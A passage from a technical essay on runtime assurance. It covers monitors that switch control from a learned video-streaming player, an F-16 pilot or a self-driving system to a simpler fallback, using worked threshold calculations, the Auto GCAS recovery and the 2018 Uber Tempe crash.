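$R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, and $T_n$ is the number of seconds playback stalls while that chunk downloads. The last sum penalises changes in quality. In the version Mao and colleagues used, bitrates are in megabits per second and $\mu$ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the reward for one chunk at the highest quality.

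Suppose the connection carries 1,000 kbps and the player has been choosing 750 kbps. It now requests one chunk at 4,300 kbps, which takes 17.2 seconds to download. If the buffer holds 20 seconds of video, playback continues and the buffer drops to 6.8 seconds. The chunk scores 3.55 points more than usual, but the penalties for jumping up and back down are 3.55 points each, for a net loss of 3.55. If the buffer had held only 4 seconds, playback would have stalled for 13.2 seconds and lost another 57 points.

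At this capacity, a chunk takes at most 16 seconds longer to download at the highest bitrate than at the lowest. If all later choices stay the same, one bad choice can therefore add at most 16 seconds of stalling, a penalty of 69 points. That loss is limited but substantial, since a 16-minute video at a steady 750 kbps earns only 180 points. The limit also depends on the connection, because if the connection fails completely, no chunk arrives at any bitrate.

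Rotman and colleagues do not state the single-decision condition, but video streaming meets it because a stall ends when the next chunk arrives and the rest of the video is still on the server. However, the fallback can't bring back a viewer who has left, and Mao and colleagues cite studies in which viewers quickly abandoned videos of poor quality. If a service counted each lost viewer as a total failure, a single 13-second stall might cause one, and the condition would not hold.

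### Three signals of uncertainty

The simplest of the three signals that Rotman and colleagues compared uses only the inputs. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for detecting novelty, learns a boundary around most of the training data and labels anything outside it as unfamiliar. After each video chunk, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the last 10 throughput measurements. It passes the latest 5 of these pairs to the support vector machine, or the latest 30 for artificial data, which varies more. The support vector machine takes less than eight seconds to train.

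Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to bad decisions, because what the controller learned may still apply. The other two signals therefore measure its output. For policy disagreement, the researchers trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data from different random starting weights. If the training data clearly favours one choice, the copies should assign similar probabilities to each bitrate. The monitor discards the two copies furthest from the average and measures how far the other three are from their own average:

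$$U_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{a} p_i(a) \log \frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the probability that copy $i$ assigns to bitrate $a$, and $\bar p(a)$ is the average over the three copies. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If all three copies assign the same probabilities, $U_\pi$ is zero. If two assign probability 1 to the highest bitrate and the third assigns probability 1 to the lowest, $U_\pi$ is about 1.91.

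Value disagreement is measured with one Pensieve and five critics, each of which estimates how much reward that Pensieve will collect from the current state. The monitor again discards the two most extreme estimates and adds up the distances of the other three from their average. If the remaining estimates are 40, 42 and 44, the disagreement is 4.

With either kind of disagreement, the monitor raises an alarm when the variance of the signal over the last five chunks exceeds a threshold. Steady disagreement therefore raises no alarm, however large it is.

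None of these signals measures the safety margin, which here is the video left in the buffer. An alarm may come while the buffer is full, and the video may also run out with no alarm, since five critics trained on the same data can agree on a wrong estimate. The threshold formula needs a bound on how much margin each decision uses up, so it cannot set thresholds for signals like these. Rotman and colleagues set their thresholds by experiment.

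### The cost of waiting for three alarms

If the player switched to the fallback at the first alarm, it would switch too often. Suppose each chunk has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. In a video of 240 chunks, at least one false alarm is almost certain, but the chance of three in a row is only about 3%. Requiring three in a row helps less than this in practice, because successive samples share most of their measurements and so false alarms tend to cluster.

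The player therefore switches to the simple rule only after three consecutive alarms from the novelty detector. For the two disagreement signals, the researchers tuned the required number of alarms together with the threshold.

The handover comes after three chunks, which hold about 12 seconds of video but can take much longer to download. At 1,000 kbps, three chunks of the highest quality take 52 seconds. The player needs 43.6 seconds of video in its buffer at the start to avoid stalling during those downloads. The buffer in the Pensieve experiments could hold 60 seconds. If the player started with only 20 seconds, playback would stall for 23.6 seconds in total.

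The first alarm may also come late, because older throughput measurements in the sample can mask the new ones after a sudden change. A sample of five pairs covers the last 14 measurements, or 56 seconds of video.

These delays are tolerable because the video can keep playing from the buffer, and if the buffer runs out, the result is a pause that the fallback can end. When the buffer is low, the fallback requests the lowest bitrate, and on a 1,000 kbps connection each chunk then adds 2.8 seconds to the buffer. A car has no comparable reserve when its cameras misread the road.

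Live television leaves less room for buffering than recorded video. *Learning in situ* (2019) describes an experiment on a live streaming service that used two-second chunks and a 15-second buffer. Three chunks hold only 6 seconds of video, but if the player requested them at 4,300 kbps over the same slow connection, it would need 21.8 seconds in the buffer to avoid a stall. The buffer can't hold that much, so shorter chunks alone do not make the wait safe.

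The fallback itself can cause a stall that a more cautious rule would avoid. Rotman and colleagues used the version of the buffer rule from the Pensieve experiments, with a reservoir of 5 seconds and a cushion of 10. When the buffer holds just over 15 seconds of video, this version requests the highest bitrate. If capacity then fell to 300 kbps, the chunk would take 57 seconds to arrive, whereas the safe area allows 10. Rotman and colleagues chose the buffer rule because it had performed well on many kinds of connection, which is weaker support than the proof that a fallback in an aircraft would need.

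### Results on familiar and unfamiliar connections

Rotman and colleagues used six datasets. Two were recordings of mobile connections, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were artificial, with each throughput value drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. The researchers trained Pensieve on each dataset and tested it on all six, which gave 6 matched and 30 mismatched pairs of training and test datasets.

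Pensieve beat the buffer rule on all the matched pairs but usually lost to it on mismatched ones. When Pensieve had trained on the Belgian data or on one of the artificial datasets, it lost nine of ten mismatched tests. In some of them, even choosing bitrates at random worked much better than Pensieve.

This conflicts with the earlier claim that Pensieve works well on new connections. The training data may explain the difference. Mao and colleagues said that Pensieve must be trained on a large enough variety of conditions, and a dataset drawn from a single distribution offers little variety.

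To compare results across datasets, Rotman and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and the buffer rule gets 1. Over the 30 mismatched pairs, all three monitors had a higher minimum, mean and median than plain Pensieve. The novelty detector had the best minimum and mean. The value-disagreement monitor had the best maximum, probably because it leaves Pensieve in control on unfamiliar connections when the critics agree.

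Policy disagreement was the weakest signal. Its median was the highest by a small margin, but its mean was below that of random choice and its minimum was far below those of the other two. Rotman and colleagues suggest that several different policies can be equally good, so the five copies disagree even on familiar data. Avoiding constant false alarms then requires a threshold so high that the monitor misses real trouble. The critics don't have this problem because they all estimate the same quantity.

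On the matched pairs, all three monitors scored higher than the buffer rule but lower than plain Pensieve. Ordinary variation sometimes looks unfamiliar, and each false alarm switches the player from Pensieve to the buffer rule, which performs worse on these pairs. A higher threshold would reduce this loss but would also leave Pensieve in control for longer on connections it cannot handle. The loss was the same for all three because Rotman and colleagues tuned the two disagreement signals to match the novelty detector's score on familiar data. The comparison covers one learned player, one fallback and one way of setting thresholds, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

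### Uncertainty and fallback in later work

Newer learned players still have trouble with unfamiliar connections. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that most of them train on limited data and generalise poorly. *ReForge* (2026) compared several on nine families of recorded connections. A learned player was the best method on all five families that its training data covered, but on only one of the other four. Three of the players scored almost the same on familiar data, so those scores did not predict which would do best elsewhere. *ReForge* suggests further study of switching between learned and model-based control, a version of which Rotman and colleagues tried six years earlier.

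A controller can also adjust to uncertainty without a handover. The player in *Video Streaming with Kairos* (2025) predicts both a median throughput and a lower value that the true throughput should exceed nine times in ten. When the buffer is low, the player uses the gap between the two to scale down its prediction, which leads it to request a lower bitrate. This adjustment is gradual and doesn't require a run of alarms.

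*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a design with a true handover for electricity grids. A learned controller proposes an action, and a monitor computes how uncertain the controller is about it. If the uncertainty score reaches a threshold, an optimisation program that respects the grid's limits chooses the action instead. The designers set the threshold from a sample of critical states. To miss at most 5% of them, for example, they would use the score that 5% of the sample falls below. The fallback takes over at the first high score, before the learned action takes effect, with no delay from counting alarms. But the 5% applies to states like those in the sample, which an unfamiliar situation may not resemble.

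Better detection does not help if the fallback performs poorly. In *Centaur* (2025), a study of automated driving, the measure that best identified failures triggered the fallback most often, so the system got a lower driving score with it than with a less accurate measure.

Several video systems from 2026 intervene when the player is in a risky state, rather than when the network is uncertain. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for connections on which Pensieve did much worse than was possible. They compared its choices with those of a better method on the same connection, and derived simple rules about the buffer level, download times and other inputs. When a rule matches the current state, it raises or lowers the proposed bitrate before the player requests the chunk. Otherwise, the player uses the bitrate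 Pensieve chose.

The first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's performance gap on the worst connections the search found, without making it worse on normal ones. Retraining Pensieve on difficult connections widened its gap on normal ones by up to 24%. Hè and colleagues compared their rules only with retraining, so their results do not show whether a risky state is a better trigger than uncertainty.

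Satellite internet is a harder setting because capacity changes quickly. *SafeSABR* (2026) tested a learned player on Starlink connections, where 28.7% of sessions stalled for more than 10 seconds in total. Further training that accounted for this risk cut the share to 17.3%, and a check on each requested bitrate reduced it further. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested a stricter check on a similar player. The share of sessions with severe stalls fell from 12.33% to 11.01%, but the quality score fell by about 1%.

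These checks change one request at a time. If the alarm is false, the viewer gets one chunk at a lower quality than the connection could have carried, and the learned player chooses again four seconds later. A mistaken correction does so little harm that the check can act on the first alarm.

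## An aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground

The F-16 fighter has a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Mistakes here can do far more harm than in a video player. If the system acts too late, the pilot may die, and if it acts unnecessarily, it interrupts a combat manoeuvre or a low-level flight. NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, spent nearly three decades developing Auto GCAS. Shortly before the system entered service in 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a US Air Force estimate that 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses came from controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

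The pilot is the primary controller. The fallback is an autopilot that performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulling up.

### The recovery of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a trainee pilot in an F-16 followed his instructor's F-16 through a hard turn over Arizona. The turn reached 8.4 g, or 8.4 times the force of gravity, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The force drained blood from the trainee's brain, and he passed out. His aircraft went into a full-power dive with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon.

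Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor radioed the trainee to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At about the time of his third call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

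The trainee woke during the dive. He told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he was confused for a second, then saw the ground approaching and pulled up. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery. At the average speed of that fall, the aircraft would have dropped at least 900 feet during his second of confusion.

The recorded warnings and radio calls could help the pilot only if he was able to respond. In December 2025, another pilot passed out in a Taiwanese F-16V, which fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before he recovered without Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that calls from his wingman woke him in time.

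### Simulating the escape path

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot started the manoeuvre now. It compares this path with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, including a safety buffer, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Once the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

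The test amounts to computing a safety margin:

$$m(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\left[z_b(t;x) - h_b(t;x)\right] - \beta$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's current state, including its position, speed and attitude. The aircraft's altitude $t$ seconds into the manoeuvre would be $z_b(t;x)$, and the height of the ground below it at that moment is $h_b(t;x)$. $T$ is the length of the simulated manoeuvre, and $\beta$ is the buffer. The system triggers when $m(x)$ falls to zero, while the aircraft is still in a recoverable state, meaning that the fallback can prevent the crash.

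This expression does not measure how well the pilot is flying. An alert pilot can dive steeply at 30,000 feet without triggering the system, because the escape manoeuvre would still work, but will trigger it in smooth, level flight towards a mountain once the escape path no longer clears the slope. The system doesn't need to detect that a pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

The pilot's response matters only because it changes the aircraft's path. If the pilot pulls up, the predicted escape path rises clear of the ground and the autopilot does not act. From the cockpit, the system seems to warn the pilot and act if the pilot does not respond, which is how some descriptions present it, including Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

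Engineers could in principle compute every recoverable state in advance and store the results, but the table would be enormous. With only 20 values each for altitude, speed, dive angle, bank angle and heading, it would need 3.2 million entries for every point on the map. Simulating one manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state is much easier, and the same simulation still works if the terrain data change.

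A rough calculation shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. In a pull-up at $n$ g, gravity cancels about one g, and the rest bends the flight path into an arc. At speed $V$ and dive angle $\gamma$, the aircraft loses about

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{V^2}{(n-1)g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

before it is level. An aircraft that descends at 900 feet a second along a 55-degree path is flying at about 1,100 feet a second. At 5 g, its pull-up takes about 8 seconds and 4,000 feet. Any time spent rolling upright adds to this.

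### Why the system can work at this speed

The developers of Auto GCAS express the margin as time available, which is how much longer the system could wait before starting the manoeuvre. If the system started the manoeuvre at zero time available, the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

If the pilot holds a steady course over flat ground, the time available falls by one second every second, whatever the speed. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the autopilot takes control $d = 3$ checks after the trigger. The margin then shrinks by $L = 0.1$ seconds with each check, and the threshold $(d+1)L$ is 0.4 seconds. An aircraft descending at 900 feet a second falls 360 feet in that time, and one descending at 300 feet a second falls 120 feet, but the same threshold works for both.

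The height that the manoeuvre needs is proportional to the square of the aircraft's speed, $V^2$, so a fast aircraft must start its recovery higher up. It can do this if it has enough height when the danger begins, as the aircraft in Arizona did.

A pilot can also use up the margin faster than a steady dive does. If the diving aircraft above were upside down and the pilot pulled 9 g, its path would steepen by about 1.6 degrees in a tenth of a second. The steepening and the descent together would use up roughly 310 feet of clearance, compared with 90 in a steady dive. The time available would then fall by about 0.35 seconds per check, and the threshold would rise to 1.4 seconds. The loss is still bounded, so a threshold that allowed for it would leave time to recover even after such a violent command.

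The system benefits from conditions that have little to do with speed. The manoeuvre lasts only seconds, and engineers know accurately how an F-16 responds to its controls. The ground does not move, and its shape has already been mapped. The space above the aircraft is usually empty, whereas a car in traffic may have no open escape path. The computer can also repeat the check many times during a dive.

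A slower aircraft can be harder to protect. The F-16 is powerful enough to climb over most obstacles, so one manoeuvre is enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that designs for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less capable aircraft may consider three or more. An aircraft that cannot climb steeply enough to clear a ridge may still be able to turn away. Such designs commonly wait until only one manoeuvre still works, then use it just before it is too late.

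Other aircraft may be flying above, so the Air Force has worked on combining Auto GCAS with a system that prevents mid-air collisions. This second system considers nine manoeuvres. On its own, such a system might avoid another aircraft by diving towards the ground. The combined system takes both dangers into account.

### Why it waits until the last moment

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

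An intervention counts as a nuisance if it comes before an alert pilot would have acted. To find that point, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery is nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

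The threshold must therefore be long enough to cover the detection delay but shorter than 1.5 seconds. In the example above, the steady dive needs 0.4 seconds, well below that limit, but the inverted 9 g pull needs 1.4 seconds, only 0.1 seconds below it. If the delay alone required more than 1.5 seconds, no threshold would be both safe and acceptable to pilots.

Researchers agree that a nuisance-free intervention is "timely and aggressive", according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). It has to be aggressive to be timely, because a gentler recovery must start earlier. At 3 g, the pull-up in the example would take about 8,000 feet instead of 4,000, so the system would have to intervene much higher, when an alert pilot might still be diving on purpose.

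Waiting to start the recovery reduces the margin for error. In the example, a recovery that starts with 1.5 seconds available clears the ground by 1,350 feet, but one that starts with half a second available clears it by only 450. If the aircraft achieves 4.5 g instead of the predicted 5, the pull-up needs nearly 600 feet more, so the aircraft survives with the earlier start but crashes with the later one.

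Pilots can control part of this trade-off. The "norm" setting has buffers large enough for most flying, while the "min" setting reduces them for very low flight and protects less. Pilots can also start a recovery by hand, interrupt one or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off, recognised its manoeuvre from training and knew that it was 98% reliable.

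These controls weaken the guarantee that runtime assurance normally gives, which is to protect the system whatever the primary controller does. Auto GCAS cannot protect a pilot who has switched it off or overrides the recovery. Giving a human pilot these controls is reasonable because the pilot may have information that the system lacks. If the primary controller were unproven software, the same controls would let it disable the protection against its own errors.

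The fallback can also take control gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also simulates a backup manoeuvre, but mixes its commands with the pilot's. The pilot has full control far from a limit, but the backup's share rises as the aircraft approaches one and can reach 100%. The researchers ran 14 tests over five flights on a modified F-16, with limits on g-force, altitude and location. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

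Blending makes a false alarm less disruptive, but a pilot flying near a limit feels the interference earlier than with a last-moment switch. The flights tested an altitude floor instead of real terrain, so they do not show whether pilots would accept blending when flying low through mountains.

### Aircraft saved and present use

By August 2016, Auto GCAS had saved four pilots in training and combat, according to Thuloweit. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of the company's Israeli branch said in a speech that the system had saved at least that many of each, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026).

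These totals count only successes, so they do not give a success rate. It is also impossible to know how many of the pilots would have recovered by themselves. But the system acts so late that few of them are likely to have done so.

The system was running on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s in 2020, according to Defence Blog. The F-35A also has it, and Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that installation began seven years earlier than planned. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would start installing it on the Super Hornet and the Growler. Israel is buying it for its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

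Auto GCAS needs digital flight controls, but older F-16s have analogue ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid flight control computer for them. Taiwan's air force, whose F-16Vs are rebuilt older aircraft, expects to equip its whole fleet by the end of 2028. The United States released new flight-control software for these aircraft in July 2026, and both countries were still testing it in October, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

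### When the manoeuvre or the data are unavailable

Auto GCAS must not act during landing, when the aircraft is meant to touch the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could endanger the tanker. It also must not act if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is pointing too far above its direction of travel, because the wings may not produce enough lift for the manoeuvre. Since lift rises with the square of speed, a 5 g pull needs at least $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times the lowest speed at which the aircraft can fly level. An aircraft that needs 130 knots for level flight cannot pull 5 g below about 290 knots. The system warns the pilot when the speed is too low for a recovery.

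If the terrain data show the ground lower than it is, the system may act too late to prevent a crash, and if they show it higher, the system may act without need. An error in the aircraft's position has the same effect over sloping ground. Next to a 45-degree slope, a sideways error of 100 feet makes the system's figure for the height of the ground wrong by 100 feet.

Wrong data about the aircraft itself can be worse. If the navigation system reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS might roll it over and pull it down into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks that its components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible. If a part it depends on has failed, it does not act. This leaves the pilot without protection, but the requirements put doing no harm ahead of preventing a collision.

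One electrical fault can disable both a pilot's instruments and the system meant to protect the pilot from mistakes. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 partially lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in South Korea. In less than 30 seconds, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, the pilot lost Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the horizon. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* records that the pilot ejected with minor injuries less than three minutes after take-off and that the aircraft crashed in a field.

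Backup instruments do not remove this risk. In December 2023, another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its main navigation unit and the backup both failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). That pilot also ejected safely. A system cannot predict an escape path without reliable data on the aircraft's position and attitude.

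The same problem complicates the case for Auto GCAS in Taiwan, where an F-16V without it disappeared over the sea in January 2026. Lawmakers called for faster installation, but the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

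## Steering and braking a car at speed

A car at speed seems to be the clearest case where a reactive monitor cannot work. Unlike the mapped ground below an F-16, people a few metres from a car may change direction at any moment, and nobody can undo a collision. The researchers who built the learned load balancer excluded self-driving vehicles from their method. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) write in *Certified Control* that automatic emergency braking, already in many cars, might act too late to prevent a collision.

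Speed is only part of the problem. Braking for a clearly visible obstacle can meet both conditions for a reactive monitor, even on a motorway. Choosing a route can fail to meet them even when there is plenty of time to decide.

### Braking for an obstacle in view

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops within

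$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 56 \text{ m}$$

so the state is recoverable only if the obstacle is at least that far away. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the car covers another 15 metres and needs 71 in total. With the obstacle only 56 metres away at the start of that half-second, the car would have 41 metres left for braking and would hit it at 15.5 m/s, more than half its original speed.

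The designer can allow for this delay with the threshold formula. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the fallback takes control $d = 5$ checks after the trigger. At a steady speed the car uses up 3 metres of its reserve per check, so the threshold is 18 metres. If the primary controller accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout, the gap shrinks while the braking distance grows. Each check then reduces the reserve by up to about 4.4 metres, and the threshold rises to about 26. The monitor should therefore trigger when the obstacle is 82 metres away, which leaves a reserve much larger than any single decision can use up.

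The calculation assumes a dry, level road, brakes that reach full force at once, and sensors that detect the obstacle from at least 82 metres. In fog that limits the view to 40 metres, an obstacle can appear well inside the threshold. A faster monitor can't detect it any sooner, so the car has to drive more slowly. The highest speed from which it can stop within 40 metres is 21.6 m/s with the half-second delay and 25.3 m/s with no delay.

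### Steering out of a lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. Suppose a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 4 m/s². After a delay of $t$ seconds it has drifted $2t^2$ metres and is moving sideways at $4t$ metres per second. The fallback now applies an equal acceleration in the opposite direction. It needs another $t$ seconds to stop the sideways movement, and the car drifts another $2t^2$ metres in that time. The total is

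$$2t^2 + 2t^2 = 4t^2$$

A margin of 0.9 metres allows a delay of about 0.47 seconds. After a delay of half a second, the car crosses the line by 10 centimetres, and after a full second it drifts 4 metres, more than the width of the lane.

Because the drift grows with the square of the delay, the first few faulty decisions look harmless. If the controller makes 20 decisions a second, and the drift during the correction is included, the first faulty decision adds 1 centimetre and the ninth adds 17. Nine decisions add up to 81 centimetres, and a tenth takes the car over the line. No single decision can take the car over the line, so the single-decision condition holds, but detection and handover together must take fewer than ten decisions. The formula $(d+1)L$ is too crude here. With $L$ set to 17 centimetres, it gives 1.53 metres for nine decisions, which would rule out a design that can in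 fact recover. The designer has to calculate the drift over the whole run of decisions instead.

A monitor may spend most of the available time detecting the fault. If the car normally wanders up to 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane, a monitor that measures only position cannot trigger before the car has drifted that far without constant false alarms. The fault takes 0.39 seconds to move the car 30 centimetres, which leaves less than a tenth of a second for the handover. Measuring sideways speed as well helps a great deal, because after 0.2 seconds the car has moved only 8 centimetres but is already drifting at 0.8 m/s.

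The faster the car is moving, the smaller the steering error that can cause the fault, even though forward speed does not appear in $4t^2$. Ignoring tyre slip, a car moving at speed $v$, with its axles a distance $\ell$ apart and its front wheels turned $\delta$ radians from straight ahead, accelerates sideways at about $v^2\delta/\ell$. If $\ell$ is 2.8 metres and the speed is 30 m/s, turning the wheels 0.7 degrees produces about 4 m/s². At 10 m/s the same angle produces only 0.44 m/s², which gives the fallback 1.4 seconds instead of 0.47.

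These figures assume that the car starts in the centre of its lane, parallel to the lines, that the fault and the correction both reach full strength immediately, and that the tyres have enough grip for the correction. If a wet road limits the correction to 2 m/s², the total drift is $6t^2$ and the allowed delay falls to 0.39 seconds. Braking at the same time leaves the tyres with less grip for steering. The painted line may not be the real limit, since a cyclist can be closer than the line and an empty hard shoulder gives more room.

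### How the time ran out in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes a timed record of what the software detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
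|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
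| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres), and the software tracked her until the crash. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a vehicle or bicycle classification lasted long enough for the software to calculate her direction, it assumed that she would travel along her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

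At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency, which its designers defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause the software could check the hazard again or the human operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. The video player in an earlier section waits for three alarms in a row for the same reason, but it can keep playing from its buffer while it waits.

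When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed that only if braking could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown, but the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB record allows a rough estimate of each delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, travelling at 43 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 27 metres, which was too far. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. So the SUV was already at the edge of the recoverable states when the emergency began, and the pause used up five-sixths of the remaining time.

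Removing the pause alone would have achieved little. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, but it had only 1.2. The SUV would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The software lost more time earlier, when it kept predicting the wrong path for her until it was too late to stop. When it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits on braking.

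The operator, who was the last fallback, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

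A reactive monitor might have prevented it too. Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving the SUV, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car would have missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

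Volvo ran this test of its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. So at 44 mph, a simple monitor with its own sensors and an immediate fallback had a good chance of acting in time.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber updated its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause, let the braking build up four times as fast, and kept Volvo's system switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the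 software can wait much longer before it has to decide whether a hazard is real.

### Allowing only actions that leave a way out

Uber's software had no plan for when it perceived the road incorrectly. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that always has such a plan. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state.

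The fallback-safe version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan pursues the task using a neural network's estimate of the state, which may come from camera images. The fallback plan uses only simple measurements, such as speed, that remain accurate when the network fails. It must lead to a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can remain safely without the network, as a drone can once it has landed.

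Let $Z_k$ be the set of all states that the system might be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, allowing for the worst disturbances and for normal errors in the network's estimate. Let $C$ be the acceptable states, $X_R$ the recovery set, and $u_0$ and $u_0^F$ the first actions of the normal plan and the fallback plan. The computer looks for the best pair of plans that satisfies

$$Z_k \subseteq C \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T, \qquad Z_{T+1} \subseteq X_R, \qquad u_0 = u_0^F$$

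The last condition matters most. Because the two plans begin with the same action, taking that action does not commit the system to the normal plan. If the network fails at the next step and the monitor triggers, the system follows the rest of the fallback plan, which the computer made while the estimate was still good, so it doesn't have to plan an escape using a bad estimate. Once the system reaches the recovery set, a simple recovery rule keeps it there.

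For a car that finds its lane by camera, this would mean taking an action only if the car could then stop without the camera, within the stretch of road the camera last captured clearly. In fog, the controller would have to slow the car before anything went wrong. The single-decision condition then holds by design, because the controller never takes an action that would leave the car unable to recover if the camera failed right afterwards.

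Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits forever if acceptable plans exist at the start and the network's errors stay within their normal range until the monitor triggers. The proof also assumes a known limit on disturbances, simple measurements that never fail, and a recovery set that engineers have found in advance. The monitor must therefore trigger at the first bad estimate. If it triggers three steps late, the system has taken three actions based on a false state, and the proof no longer applies.

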